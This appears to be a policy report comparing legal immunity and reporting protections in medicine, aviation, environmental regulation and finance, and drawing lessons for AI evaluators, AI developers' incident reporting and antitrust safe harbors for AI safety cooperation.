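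The same review contains some indirect evidence on avoidance. Several studies found that caps increased the number of physicians in a state, though others found no change. Pesko and colleagues (2017) compared specialties and found an increase only in those with a high risk of malpractice suits. This makes it more likely that the caps were responsible, since a growing economy, for example, should have attracted physicians of every kind. But some of these physicians may have moved from other states, which would not increase the number in the country as a whole.

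### Patients who cannot sue

A damage cap reduces liability but doesn't remove it. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) examines what doctors do without liability, using the US Military Health System, which insures service members and their families. Active-duty patients cannot sue over negligent care at a military hospital, but their dependents can, and so can retirees. Every patient in the system can sue over negligent care at a civilian hospital.

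| Patient | Care at a military hospital | Care at a civilian hospital |
|---|---|---|
| On active duty | Cannot sue | Can sue |
| Dependent or retiree | Can sue | Can sue |

A comparison of active-duty patients in the two kinds of hospital would mix up immunity with everything else that differs between them. Frakes, Gruber and Justicz (2023), in *Public and Private Options in Practice*, found, for instance, that off-base childbirth care used slightly more resources and had notably better outcomes. Frakes and Gruber therefore used dependents and retirees to estimate the ordinary difference between hospitals and subtracted it:

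effect of immunity = (active-duty on base − active-duty off base) − (others on base − others off base)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that active-duty patients receive 8 percent less care on base than off base, and that the other patients receive 3 percent less. The 3 percent reflects how military hospitals work in general, so the estimated effect of immunity is the remaining 5 percentage points.

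This comparison works only if any other differences between the two groups are the same at both kinds of hospital. For example, seriously ill active-duty patients might go to civilian hospitals more often than seriously ill dependents do. Frakes and Gruber checked this by predicting how much treatment each patient would need from their age, sex, diagnosis and other recorded characteristics. The predicted gap between active-duty and other patients was almost the same on and off base. But doctors may also know things about a patient that aren't in the records.

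Hospital closures helped with this problem because the patients who lived nearby had not chosen them. Fifteen military hospitals stopped taking inpatients during the study period, 2003 to 2013, mostly because of a national program of base closures. For people living within 40 miles of a base hospital at the start, a closure reduced the likelihood of inpatient care at any military hospital by 23 percent. Active-duty patients gained the right to sue when they moved to civilian care, while dependents had always had it. At about the same time as care shifted to civilian hospitals, treatment of active-duty patients became more intensive relative to other patients. Leaving out any one closure did not change the result.

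Both approaches suggest that immunity reduces inpatient spending by about 5 percent. NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) reports that diagnostic testing fell by 22 percent. Doctors seem to have cut extra tests much more readily than other care.

The 5 percent is a rough estimate, and Frakes and Gruber call their evidence "suggestive". Their estimates ranged from about 5 to 7 percent when they used only whether a nearby hospital had closed, and not how far patients then lived from the next one. The estimates were only about 2 to 4 percent for conditions that needed immediate treatment, where doctors presumably have less choice about what to do. They ranged from roughly 4 to 13 percent when the sample included children and people over 60.

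Frakes and Gruber looked at deaths, unplanned readmissions within 30 days and patient safety incidents, and found no measurable harm to patients. The NBER summary calls these results "not dispositive", partly because harm was rare. About 0.5 percent of patients died within 90 days and 1.5 percent had a safety incident. At rates this low, a study can miss an increase that would matter a lot to the people affected.

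Civilian doctors might respond differently to immunity. Military doctors are more likely to earn a salary, so they may not make more money by ordering extra tests. A civilian doctor who profits from tests might keep ordering them even with immunity. Active-duty patients are also healthier than most people, and it isn't clear whether doctors treat healthy patients more or less defensively.

Even without immunity, military doctors have less to fear than civilian ones, because dependents bring their claims against the US government and the doctor doesn't pay the damages. But after a settlement or judgment, a committee decides whether the doctor was negligent. If so, the doctor's name goes into the National Practitioner Data Bank, which can affect their later career, according to ACEP Now. The prospect of a damaged record and an unpleasant dispute may therefore be enough to change how doctors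 treat patients. The estimate could be too low if doctors who treat both groups on a base carry their habits from one to the other.

Courtemanche and Garuccio describe a second study of the same system, in which Frakes and Gruber (2020) found that immunity increased cesarean sections, with no evidence of an effect on birth outcomes. Fear of lawsuits may have led doctors to avoid the operation, which would be a rare measured example of avoidance. The increase shows that immunity can lead professionals to do more as well as less. In the interview *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*, the answer to a question about the first study was that defensive medicine exists but has a limited effect on US health spending.

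### Whether lawsuits keep doctors careful

*Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies and mostly found no association between stronger liability and better care. It found no link between liability and avoidable hospitalizations or readmissions. Of 12 studies that used other measures, such as safety indicators and patient satisfaction, seven found no association and five found a significant one in some analyses. These results give little support, among doctors, to the usual objection to immunity, which is that people take less care when nobody can sue them.

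The accompanying editorial, *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care*, warns that Mello and colleagues' method may have hidden real effects. They combined studies of subtle legal changes with studies of insurance premiums and the number of claims. If some of these barely changed the pressure doctors felt, a finding of no effect on quality would be weak evidence about what happens when the pressure changes a lot. Causation can also run the other way, because bad care leads to claims.

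Some studies found harm. Zabinski and Black (2022), as reported by Courtemanche and Garuccio, found more non-fatal patient safety incidents after states adopted damage caps, but no change in mortality after hospitalization. Cotet (2012) found more deaths from medical and surgical complications. These findings are in the minority, but they concern the mistakes a careless doctor would make.

The standard the law sets may matter more than the size of the penalty. In *Does medical malpractice law improve health care quality?* (2016), Frakes and Jena found some evidence that care improved when states began to hold doctors to a higher clinical standard, but no evidence that it got worse when states capped damages or accepted a lower standard. According to Courtemanche and Garuccio, the improvement occurred only in areas where quality had been low.

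On balance, removing or limiting liability does not seem to make most doctors noticeably careless. But doctors who can't be sued still have a license to lose, colleagues who see their work and an employer who can discipline them. The evidence does not show how they would behave without these other checks.

Immunity also takes away one way for injured patients to get compensation, a harm that measures of quality do not capture. Congress has since given service members an alternative to a lawsuit by allowing the Defense Secretary to settle and pay their malpractice claims, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Military Medical Malpractice and the Feres Doctrine*. Pacific Legal Foundation's *The Feres Doctrine* reports that the military received 597 claims from 2020 to 2024 and approved 20. The foundation is an advocacy group that criticizes the ban on lawsuits, and some of the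 rejected claims may have been weak. Still, a service member with a strong claim is much less likely than a civilian to get a hearing in court.

### Why protecting apologies backfired

A legislature can also protect one kind of conduct without changing the rest of malpractice law. Thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia have passed apology laws, which prevent patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence in a malpractice trial. Legislators assumed that doctors would apologize more freely, and that patients who received an apology would be less likely to sue and more willing to settle (McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi, *"Sorry" Is Never Enough*, 2019).

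McMichael and colleagues found that apology laws made doctors who were not surgeons more likely to be sued and raised the average payment to resolve a claim against them. The laws had no substantial effect on either for surgeons. The probable explanation is that patients may not know about a mistake such as a missed diagnosis until the doctor apologizes. They cannot use the apology in court, but they can hire a lawyer and look for other evidence. After a failed operation, patients are more likely to suspect a mistake already.

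Apology laws didn't make doctors less defensive either. *The Failure of "Sorry"* (McMichael, 2017) examined more than 16 million hospital stays for heart attacks and found that the laws increased the resources doctors used. *Insuring Apologies* (McMichael, 2020) estimates that they raised malpractice premiums by 10 to 16 percent, or about $5,000 a year for surgeons and $7,200 for obstetricians. The increase for surgeons is hard to reconcile with the finding that their risk of a claim hardly changed, unless insurers spread the cost of other doctors' claims or the two datasets differ. All three studies share an author, so an independent replication would be valuable.

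Apology laws protect a statement but not the mistake it reveals. A protection for AI researchers could fail in the same way if it covered a report to the developer but not the test behind it. A researcher who trusted such a rule might describe how they got around a model's safeguards, and the developer could then ban them for running the test. Aviation regulators have dealt with a similar problem by limiting penalties for some errors that pilots report.

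### How far the comparison with AI evaluators goes

A surgeon who turns away complicated patients and a researcher who chooses milder attacks on a model are both avoiding work that might be valuable but could get them into trouble. Other people bear the consequences, because the patients have to find another surgeon and the public doesn't learn about a dangerous flaw.

The person who sues a doctor is usually a patient who says the doctor injured them. An AI evaluator more often threatens the developer's interests, by revealing a flaw that embarrasses it or delays a product. If a court or legislature stops the developer from suing over an accurate finding, no injured person loses compensation. This makes the case for immunity stronger for evaluators than for doctors, except when an evaluator's actions can harm people who had no part in the test, such as leaking users' private conversations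 or publishing working instructions for a weapon. Immunity from those people's claims would deny them compensation, as a doctor's immunity would deny it to injured patients.

The 5 percent effect in the military study is not a reliable estimate of how much immunity would increase AI testing. Protection might change researchers' behavior more than it changed doctors' behavior, because an outside researcher can drop a project altogether, while doctors have to treat their patients somehow. Researchers also rarely have malpractice-style insurance, so a lawsuit could cost them far more of their own money. But immunity from lawsuits would do nothing for researchers who mainly fear losing an account or a job.

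A safe harbor would most likely increase AI testing modestly overall, and more so for the particular tests that people now avoid for legal reasons. In the military hospitals, too, the effect on diagnostic tests was much larger than the effect on total spending. Researchers would also have to know about the protection and believe in it. Doctors in low-risk states reported almost as much defensive medicine as doctors in high-risk states, so a change in the law may do little until researchers have seen it work.

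The medical evidence gives some reason to doubt that immunity would make AI evaluators reckless, but only if something replaces the discipline that licensing and colleagues impose on doctors. Proposals to give immunity to licensed AI auditors could rely on the threat of losing the license. An outside tester with an ordinary account has no license, so protection for outsiders would need conditions on how they test and what they publish.

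The military's treatment of dependents suggests another way to limit the harm. Dependents can claim compensation from the government without making the doctor pay. A university or a public fund could similarly compensate people injured by an AI test, so that they could still make a claim without an honest mistake ruining the evaluator.

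## Immunity for reporting one's own failures: pilots, factories and AI developers

A pilot who admits a mistake to the aviation regulator runs much the same risk as a doctor who apologizes to a patient, because the admission may reveal a mistake the regulator didn't know about. Apology laws kept the doctor's words out of court but still allowed a lawsuit over the mistake. In US aviation, one rule protects the pilot's report and another limits the penalty for the error it describes.

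### What a pilot gets for reporting

The Aviation Safety Reporting System collects reports of things that went wrong, or nearly did, in flight or on the ground. The US space agency, NASA, runs it for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation and can fine pilots or suspend their licenses. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) invites pilots, controllers, flight attendants, mechanics, dispatchers and anyone else to report "actual or potential discrepancies and deficiencies" in aviation safety. A report can be about the writer's own error, someone else's error or a confusing chart.

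Suppose a pilot has permission to climb to 10,000 feet, misreads a setting and reaches 10,400 before she notices. She sends NASA a form describing what happened and why. NASA's analysts, who include retired controllers and active and retired pilots, may call her with questions. They remove her name and other identifying details before adding the account to a public database. They return the part of the form that carried her name, stamped with the date, so she can prove she reported.

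A federal regulation forbids the FAA to use the pilot's report against her, but if radar recorded the climb, the FAA can use that. The law firm Shackelford's *FAA Updates Aviation Safety Reporting Program* explains that the program waives only the sanction, so the FAA can still find that she broke a rule. To get the waiver, according to NASA (2021), she must prove that she sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when she became aware of it or should have. The FAA will not waive the sanction if she broke the rule deliberately, if the event involved a crime or an accident, if it showed that she wasn't competent to fly, or if the FAA has found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years.

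The following table assumes that the FAA has evidence of its own, such as radar data.

| What happened | Can the FAA use the report against her? | Can it fine or suspend her? |
|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake, reported in time, clean record | No | No |
| Honest mistake, reported too late | No | Yes |
| Deliberate but not criminal violation, reported in time | No | Yes |
| Honest mistake, reported in time, but with another violation in the past five years | No | Yes |
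| Accident or crime | Yes | Yes |

NASA tells people not to use the system to report accidents or crimes, and forwards any such reports to the responsible agencies with the names still attached.

These terms give pilots a selfish reason to report, whereas most protections only make speaking up less risky. A pilot usually has to decide within 10 days, when she may not know whether anyone noticed her mistake. Reporting takes a few minutes and may save her license, and staying silent gains her nothing because the FAA can't use the report against her. *NASA ASRS Reports*, from the pilots' association AOPA, says that pilots often report to get the waiver.

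The waiver binds only the FAA, so an airline could still discipline the pilot and an injured passenger could still sue. The waiver is also hard to use twice, because a violation that the FAA finds but doesn't punish still counts against the pilot for the next five years.

### Why NASA collects the reports

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the ground, but their warning didn't reach TWA. The FAA set up a reporting program the next year and promised limited immunity. However, pilots and controllers were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses.

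NASA, which knew about aviation and had no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports in April 1976. By its count, it received roughly 400 reports a month in the early years and around 100,000 a year by the late 2010s.

We can't tell how much of this increase came from the move to NASA. The FAA had run the program for less than a year, which is too short for a good comparison. Air traffic also grew, filing became easier, and NASA now receives additional reports through separate programs for airline employees and air traffic controllers.

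The FAA narrowed the immunity in 1979, and a critic at a congressional hearing called this "a return to ignorance". Reporting still grew over the following decades. Pilots therefore don't seem to need full immunity to report, as long as they trust whoever receives the report and know what protection they get for sending it.

The number of reports doesn't measure the accident rate, because the system isn't meant for accidents, reporting is voluntary, and two pilots and a controller may all describe the same event. If the FAA began detecting altitude errors automatically, more pilots would file reports to get the waiver, even if they made no more errors than before. A fall in reports could mean that flying had become safer or that pilots had stopped trusting NASA. The accounts are more useful than the totals because they explain how an error happened, which radar can't show.

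### Factories that audit themselves

Companies have a similar problem when they check whether they are obeying the law. In the early 1990s the brewer Coors studied air pollution from its Colorado brewery, found much more than anyone had realized, and told the state. Colorado imposed a penalty of about $1 million, which it later reduced. Other companies could conclude that they were better off not checking for violations.

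The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) responded to such complaints with an audit policy in 1995, which it revised in 2000. A pollution fine usually has two parts. One recovers what a company saved by breaking the rule, and the other punishes the company according to how serious the violation was. The EPA drops the punitive part if the company finds the violation through a systematic audit, discloses it within 21 days and corrects it, normally within 60 days. The company must also come forward before the government finds out. The policy excludes repeat violations and those that cause serious harm.

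*Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) points out that when a company confesses to a violation, the EPA can still collect what the company saved by it. This prevents companies from profiting from a violation and then confessing, but it also makes confession expensive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a factory saved $200,000 by putting off a new filter and would owe another $300,000 in penalties if caught. If it confesses, it pays $200,000. If it says nothing and has a 10 percent chance of being caught, it expects to pay $50,000 (10% × $500,000). Leaving aside the cost of the filter, which it may have to buy either way, confessing saves it money only if the chance of being caught is above 40 percent.

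A company with a missing form, on the other hand, may have saved almost nothing by breaking the rule, so confessing costs it little. Consistent with this, Pfaff and Sanchirico found that more than 90 percent of disclosed violations concerned reporting and record-keeping, and that disclosed violations were very different from those inspectors detected. The policy may have led companies to confess mainly to the violations that mattered least. Some may even have confessed to small violations to distract regulators from larger problems.

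Many states went further than the EPA. An audit privilege keeps a company's audit documents out of court, while an immunity law waives penalties for violations that the company reports and corrects. According to an EPA list that Pfaff and Sanchirico reproduce, 20 states had both by August 2001, five had only a privilege and one had only immunity.

Jodi Short, a law professor, and Michael Toffel of Harvard Business School examined which facilities used the federal policy. Facilities were more likely to disclose violations if they had recently faced an inspection or enforcement action, or if the EPA had singled them out for extra scrutiny. Larger facilities also disclosed more. Short and Toffel found some evidence that state immunity encouraged disclosure, but none that audit privileges did.

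Immunity may matter more than the study suggests. The study measured disclosures to the EPA, and a state's immunity law doesn't stop the EPA from imposing a federal penalty. The law might have had a larger effect on disclosures to the state itself. The result for inspections is also uncertain, because regulators don't choose facilities at random, and those they inspect may have more to disclose. But the result makes sense. A company that expects to be caught has more to gain from a reduced penalty, so a promise of leniency probably works best when staying silent is risky.

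Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, asked whether companies that disclose their own violations are policing themselves. They found that companies complied better after disclosing violations, and that regulators scrutinized them less. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Virtue or Else* reports Short's finding that promises to self-police led to better compliance only under certain conditions. Companies were more likely to keep their promises when regulators inspected heavily, and less likely if they already had a poor record.

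Guerrero and Innes compared industries across states from 1989 to 2003. They found that audit privileges and limited immunity tended to reduce toxic pollution and government enforcement activity, while sweeping immunity increased toxic pollution and government inspections. They argue that companies have less reason to prevent pollution when they expect no punishment.

The finding that privileges reduced pollution is compatible with Short and Toffel's finding that they had no effect on disclosure, because a privilege lets a company find a leak and fix it without telling the EPA. If companies did this, the number of disclosures is a poor measure of whether a protection works.

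### Why an AI developer might prefer not to know

AI developers also have to decide how hard to look for problems. Suppose a company tests whether its chatbot encourages self-harm and finds that it sometimes does. If a user later comes to harm and the family sues, the family's lawyers can demand the company's internal records. The test may be their best evidence, since it shows that the company knew about the danger before the injury. That knowledge can help prove negligence and, in some cases, justify punitive damages, which a court awards to punish a defendant.

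In this invented example, a flaw would lead to 10 lawsuits, each over a separate injury and worth $2 million if the plaintiff wins. Plaintiffs win 20 percent of these cases if the company never tested for the flaw, and 60 percent if they can show the jury a test that found it. If the company doesn't test, it expects to pay $4 million (10 × 20% × $2 million). If it tests and makes a partial fix that prevents five of the injuries, it expects to pay $6 million (5 × 60% × $2 million), which is $2 million more. Testing would save the company money only if the fix prevented more than two-thirds of the injuries.

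The law gives companies some reason to look for problems anyway. Negligence depends on what a company should have known as well as what it did know, so never testing can itself be negligent. A company that found a problem and worked hard to fix it can tell the jury so. US federal courts also generally don't allow plaintiffs to prove negligence by showing that a company fixed a hazard after an injury, but this rule usually doesn't exclude evidence of the investigation that led to the fix.

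A company can also involve its lawyers in the research and claim attorney-client privilege, which keeps confidential legal advice out of court. This can make the company willing to investigate something it would otherwise avoid, but it can also keep the findings from the engineers who need them and from outside experts who might notice that the fix doesn't work.

No study appears to have measured how often AI developers avoid tests for legal reasons, but a dispute at Meta shows how legal concerns may affect a company's research. In September 2025 two former researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, told a Senate subcommittee that Meta had suppressed research into harm to children in its virtual-reality products, and that its lawyers had controlled what researchers could study and record. Documents that current and former employees gave to Congress described advice to involve lawyers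 in sensitive work so that privilege would protect it, and to avoid wording that suggested something was illegal. Sattizahn also said his boss had ordered the deletion of a recording in which a German teenager said strangers had sexually propositioned his younger brother in virtual reality.

Meta called the claims "nonsense" and said they relied on selectively leaked documents. It said it had never had a blanket ban on research with young people, and had approved nearly 180 studies by its virtual-reality division on social issues, including youth safety, since the start of 2022. On the deletion, it said privacy law requires companies to delete data about children under 13 if they collected it without a parent's consent.

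Meta's count of studies makes it unlikely that the company stopped such research altogether. But Meta could have approved many studies while its lawyers kept researchers away from the most damaging questions. Immunity from lawsuits might not have changed much. According to the employees, Meta tightened its rules after Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked internal research to the press in 2021, so the company may have feared bad publicity as much as lawsuits.

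One possible remedy is to copy the aviation rule and keep a developer's own test results out of court while allowing other evidence. An injured user could still present the chatbot conversations, just as the FAA can still use radar, but would lose the best evidence of what the company knew. This could prevent the user from winning compensation, whereas the FAA gives up only a penalty when it grants a pilot a waiver. The rule would be easier to justify if the developer had to fix the flaw promptly and tell someone outside the company about it.

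### The RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed a broader protection in June 2025. Her Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act, or RISE Act, would give AI developers immunity from civil lawsuits over errors their products make when licensed professionals, such as doctors or lawyers, use those products to serve clients. To qualify, a developer would have to publish a model card, which describes how it trained and tested the model, and a specification of how the model should behave. It would also have to tell professionals about the product's known limitations and failures.

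The bill tries to reward openness. A developer that discovered an important new failure would have 30 days to update its documents or lose protection. But it could keep its immunity by not looking for failures, since it would only have to describe the ones it knows about. The EPA's policy avoids this problem by reducing penalties only for companies that disclose their violations, and it gives the full reduction only for violations found through systematic audits.

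Critics argue that such immunity shields negligence, and they have a point, because the bill's immunity excludes recklessness and deliberate misconduct but still covers carelessness. A patient could still sue a doctor who relied on a model's bad answer, even though the doctor may have had no way to test the model. Guerrero and Innes's finding on sweeping immunity makes the critics' worry reasonable, although a chatbot is very different from a factory.

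The RISE Act would also do nothing for someone who uses a chatbot at home, because that person uses the product without a professional. The Senate referred the bill to its Judiciary Committee, and it does not appear to have advanced since. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

### Keeping incident reports confidential

A legislature can also require developers to report serious failures and limit who sees the reports. California did this in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. Large developers must report certain critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These reports are exempt from California's public-records law, so a journalist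 can't obtain them by request. The office will publish anonymized summaries.

As in the aviation system, the office that receives the reports does not itself sue developers for violating the act. The state attorney general does that. But the office can share reports with other state agencies, so it doesn't separate developers from those who might punish them the way NASA does for pilots. And exempting the reports from public-records requests doesn't stop an injured person's lawyer from demanding the company's own copy.

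Confidentiality therefore protects developers mainly from publicity. That may be enough to get franker reports, but companies still have an incentive not to look for incidents, because they can't report what they never detected. Confidentiality also means that a researcher who would recognize a pattern in the full reports has to rely on whatever the state chooses to summarize.

### Letting competitors warn each other

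A developer that finds a dangerous weakness in its model may want to warn its competitors, whose models could have the same one. Antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, can make the developer's lawyers nervous. The law already allows a lot of safety cooperation in principle, but Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) argues that it isn't clear enough for company lawyers to let researchers contact their counterparts at other companies directly.

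Its main example is distillation, in which a company trains a model on the outputs of someone else's. US developers accuse Chinese competitors of doing this on a large scale. Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, testified that its members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify such attacks, and had not discussed how to counter them because of antitrust concerns. The International Center for Law & Economics points to a 2025 joint safety test by OpenAI and Anthropic that covered only publicly released models. The center cites an analysis in Lawfare and suggests that antitrust concerns may deter companies from jointly testing unreleased ones.

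That is weak evidence of a chilling effect, because a company has other good reasons to keep an unreleased model from a competitor. Just Security's article also admits that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may limit cooperation. Its authors had developed a similar proposal and advised the sponsors of the bill they recommend.

Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced that bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, in the U.S. Senate in July 2026. It would protect two kinds of conduct from antitrust law. Companies could share information and help each other with specified risks, such as AI that substantially helps someone build a biological weapon or becomes harder for its developer to shut down. They could also agree to delay or limit the development or release of AI to reduce those risks.

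The bill sets several conditions to prevent abuse. A company that is sued would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only for safety, although the bill allows other motives to play an "insubstantial part". A company that receives information must use it for safety and have internal controls against other uses. Before jointly delaying a model, companies must tell the Justice Department which risk they are addressing and what they plan to restrict. The department could ask a court to stop them if they failed to prove their case, or if the delay was likely to make AI more dangerous overall.

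The conditions on delays are looser than they first appear. Companies must notify the Justice Department but needn't wait for its approval, and the notice would be exempt from public-records requests. The bill excludes price-fixing, dividing up markets and boycotts from its protection for information sharing, but it doesn't repeat this exclusion for coordinated delays. A court could still find that such conduct wasn't solely for safety. But competitors and customers might not learn about the agreement until much later, and they would be unlikely to sue before then.

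The bill leaves it to a court, which has no commercial stake, to judge whether companies acted in good faith. But the court would rule only after the companies had acted, so their lawyers would still face some uncertainty. An earlier version, which Representative Bob Latta filed as an amendment in June (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), gave some weight to whether the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) thought companies were acting in bad faith. The FTC and the Justice Department are the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law.

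Critics doubt the companies' motives. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules and antitrust exemptions at the same time (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). In October the Trump administration dismissed the companies' bid as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). The Schiff–Banks bill is narrower than the exemption the companies sought, which was meant to allow a coordinated slowdown.

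Antitrust experts are also wary. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a group of them about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new AI capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance from the enforcement agencies. One warned of "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards" in the name of safety. The question concerned the more controversial half of the bill, so these experts may not oppose protection for sharing a warning about a flaw.

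Guidance would be easier to correct than a statute, but like the Justice Department's promise to security researchers, it doesn't bind private plaintiffs or states. Companies can also ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance, which ProMarket recommends as a safeguard against cartels. But these reviews often take months, according to Just Security's article, and that is too long to delay a warning about a flaw that attackers are already using.

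There is a precedent for doing both. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC announced that antitrust law should not prevent companies from sharing information about cyber threats. Companies remained uncertain, and in 2015 Congress exempted such sharing from antitrust law. The AI bill copies much of the 2015 exemption's approach. But a stopgap measure keeps that exemption in force only until December 11, 2026, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

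The Senate referred the AI bill to its Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5105* (2026), and members of both parties sponsored a companion bill in the House. Senators had also secured a narrow exemption in the annual defense policy bill earlier in the year, according to Gold's September article, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026). As of early December, there is no sign that either version has become law.

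The bill would protect developers only from antitrust claims. If a company warned its competitors about a dangerous flaw, an injured user who sued the company could still use the warning as evidence. The bill would make it safer for companies to share what they already know, but it would do little to encourage a company that has decided not to look for flaws to start looking.

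## Whistleblowers in finance: what the laws delivered

When a company keeps a problem secret, the public may find out only if an employee speaks up. US financial law encourages this in two ways. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gives employees of publicly traded companies the right to complain to the government if their employer retaliates against them for reporting fraud. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the financial markets, pays people whose information helps it win a large case. In the rule B > p × C + A, Sarbanes-Oxley should lower the expected cost of speaking up, and Dodd-Frank's payments should raise the benefit.

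Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after the energy company Enron collapsed. Sherron Watkins, an accountant there, had told the chief executive that the company was manipulating its finances. Her supervisor then tried to fire her, and Enron asked its outside lawyers whether it could. They advised that neither Texas nor federal law protected her, according to *Sarbanes-Oxley's Whistleblower Provisions* (Moberly, 2012). Congress learned of this advice and wrote protection for whistleblowers into the act, and one advocate called the result "the promised land".

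### One complaint from filing to remedy

Suppose an accountant at a listed company tells her manager that the company is recording sales it never made, and the company fires her on March 1. She has 180 days, until August 28, to file a complaint with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), a Labor Department agency that mostly deals with workplace hazards. Before Congress extended the deadline in 2010, she would have had 90 days.

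According to *Unfulfilled Expectations*, Moberly's 2007 study of retaliation complaints under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a whistleblower must show that she reported something the act covers, such as securities fraud or a violation of SEC rules. She must also show that the company knew about her report and treated her worse, and that the report was a "contributing factor" in that treatment. She doesn't have to be right about the fraud as long as her belief was reasonable. Telling a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress is enough, but telling only a newspaper generally isn't.

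Sarbanes-Oxley's rules on proof favor the whistleblower. Suppose a company is cutting jobs, and a manager chooses an employee partly because her report annoyed him. She has to prove only that the report played some part in the decision, whereas many other employment laws would require her to prove that she would have kept her job if she had stayed silent. The company can still win, but it needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her without the report, which is more than showing that it probably would have.

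If OSHA sides with a fired whistleblower, it orders the company to give her back her job with the seniority she would have had, and to pay her lost wages with interest, her legal fees and compensation for other losses. OSHA can require the company to take her back while it appeals, although federal courts have disagreed about whether they can enforce such an order.

Either side has 30 days to ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge, who works for the Labor Department and considers the case afresh. The loser can appeal to the department's review board and then to a federal appeals court. If the department hasn't finished within 180 days, the employee can take the case to a federal trial court instead. Many employees get this option, because OSHA's investigation alone took an average of 127 days in fiscal 2005.

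Even a large award may bring no money for years if the employer appeals. In September 2022, OSHA ordered Wells Fargo to pay a whistleblower $22 million, EHS Daily Advisor reports. The bank said it would appeal, according to JD Supra.

### How many employees won

Moberly examined more than 700 decisions from the early years of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. OSHA decided 361 complaints and sided with the employee in 13 of them, or 3.6 percent. Administrative law judges sided with the employee in 6 of 93 cases, or 6.5 percent. Airline employees who reported safety problems won 9.8 percent of their OSHA cases, even though Congress had based the Sarbanes-Oxley procedure on theirs.

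Most employees who lost did so at least partly because of a legal defect in their complaint, not simply because the company had a better explanation for firing them. Such defects contributed to two-thirds of the employers' wins at OSHA and 95 percent of their wins before judges. A third of the employees who lost before a judge had missed the 90-day deadline. Others worked for a private subsidiary or contractor that the judges thought the act didn't cover, or had reported a kind of misconduct that fell outside it.

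When OSHA did consider why the company had acted, it sided with the employee in only 10.7 percent of cases, compared with 55.6 percent for the judges. Moberly concludes that OSHA often misapplied the rules on proof. However, the judges' percentage comes from fewer than a dozen cases, and weak claims had mostly dropped out before that point.

Some of these legal obstacles have since shrunk. In 2010 Congress doubled the time allowed for filing a complaint and clarified that the act covers many subsidiaries. The Labor Department's review board took a broader view of protected reports in 2011, and in 2014 the Supreme Court extended protection to employees of private contractors that work for public companies. But the win rate at OSHA did not rise, according to the agency's latest published breakdown by law.

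| Sarbanes-Oxley complaints at OSHA | August 2002 to July 2005 (Moberly) | Fiscal 2018 to 2023 (OSHA) | Fiscal 2023 alone (OSHA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision for the employee | 13 | 9 | 2 |
| Decision for the employer | 348 | 466 | 73 |
| Settlement | 57 | 156 | 17 |
| Withdrawal | 72 | 83 | 10 |
| Employee moved the case to federal court | Not counted separately | 89 | 12 |
| Arbitration | 1 | Not counted separately | Not counted separately |
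| Total | 491 | 803 | 114 |
| Employee's share of decisions | 3.6% | 1.9% | 2.7% |
| Decision for the employee or settlement, as share of total | 14% | 21% | 17% |

### What a low win rate can mean

Companies have a reason to settle cases they expect to lose, which takes strong cases out of the win rate and leaves weaker ones. In fiscal 2023, there were more than eight settlements for every win. Not all of these settlements count as successes, because some companies pay a small sum just to avoid legal costs or bad publicity. Moberly asked the Labor Department for the settlement amounts but hadn't received them when he published.

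The Center for Public Integrity's *Federal bureaucracy dismisses most Sarbanes-Oxley whistleblower claims* reports another explanation from employers' lawyers, who said the complaints were often weak. An employee who expects to be fired for poor performance could report something in the hope of gaining protection. Win rates can't rule this out, because nobody knows how many of the complaints deserved to succeed.

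But weak claims are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Between fiscal 2006 and 2008, OSHA decided 488 Sarbanes-Oxley complaints in a row for the employer, according to Moberly's 2012 article. The Labor Department's inspector general later reviewed OSHA's investigations under Sarbanes-Oxley and two other laws. About 80 percent of the investigations lacked at least one element that OSHA's own manual treated as essential, and in 23 percent the investigator never formally interviewed the complainant. Separately, government auditors found that between a third and a half of investigators said they had received no training on Sarbanes-Oxley.

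These audits date from 2009 and 2010, and OSHA then reviewed its program. But Conn Maciel Carey's *Proposed Changes to DOL’s Administration of Whistleblower Protections* reports that OSHA's whistleblower staff fell from 145 in 2023 to 114 in 2025, while complaints rose. The agency's budget request for fiscal 2027 proposed moving 38 of those employees to a new office that would handle complaints under Sarbanes-Oxley and more than 20 other laws.

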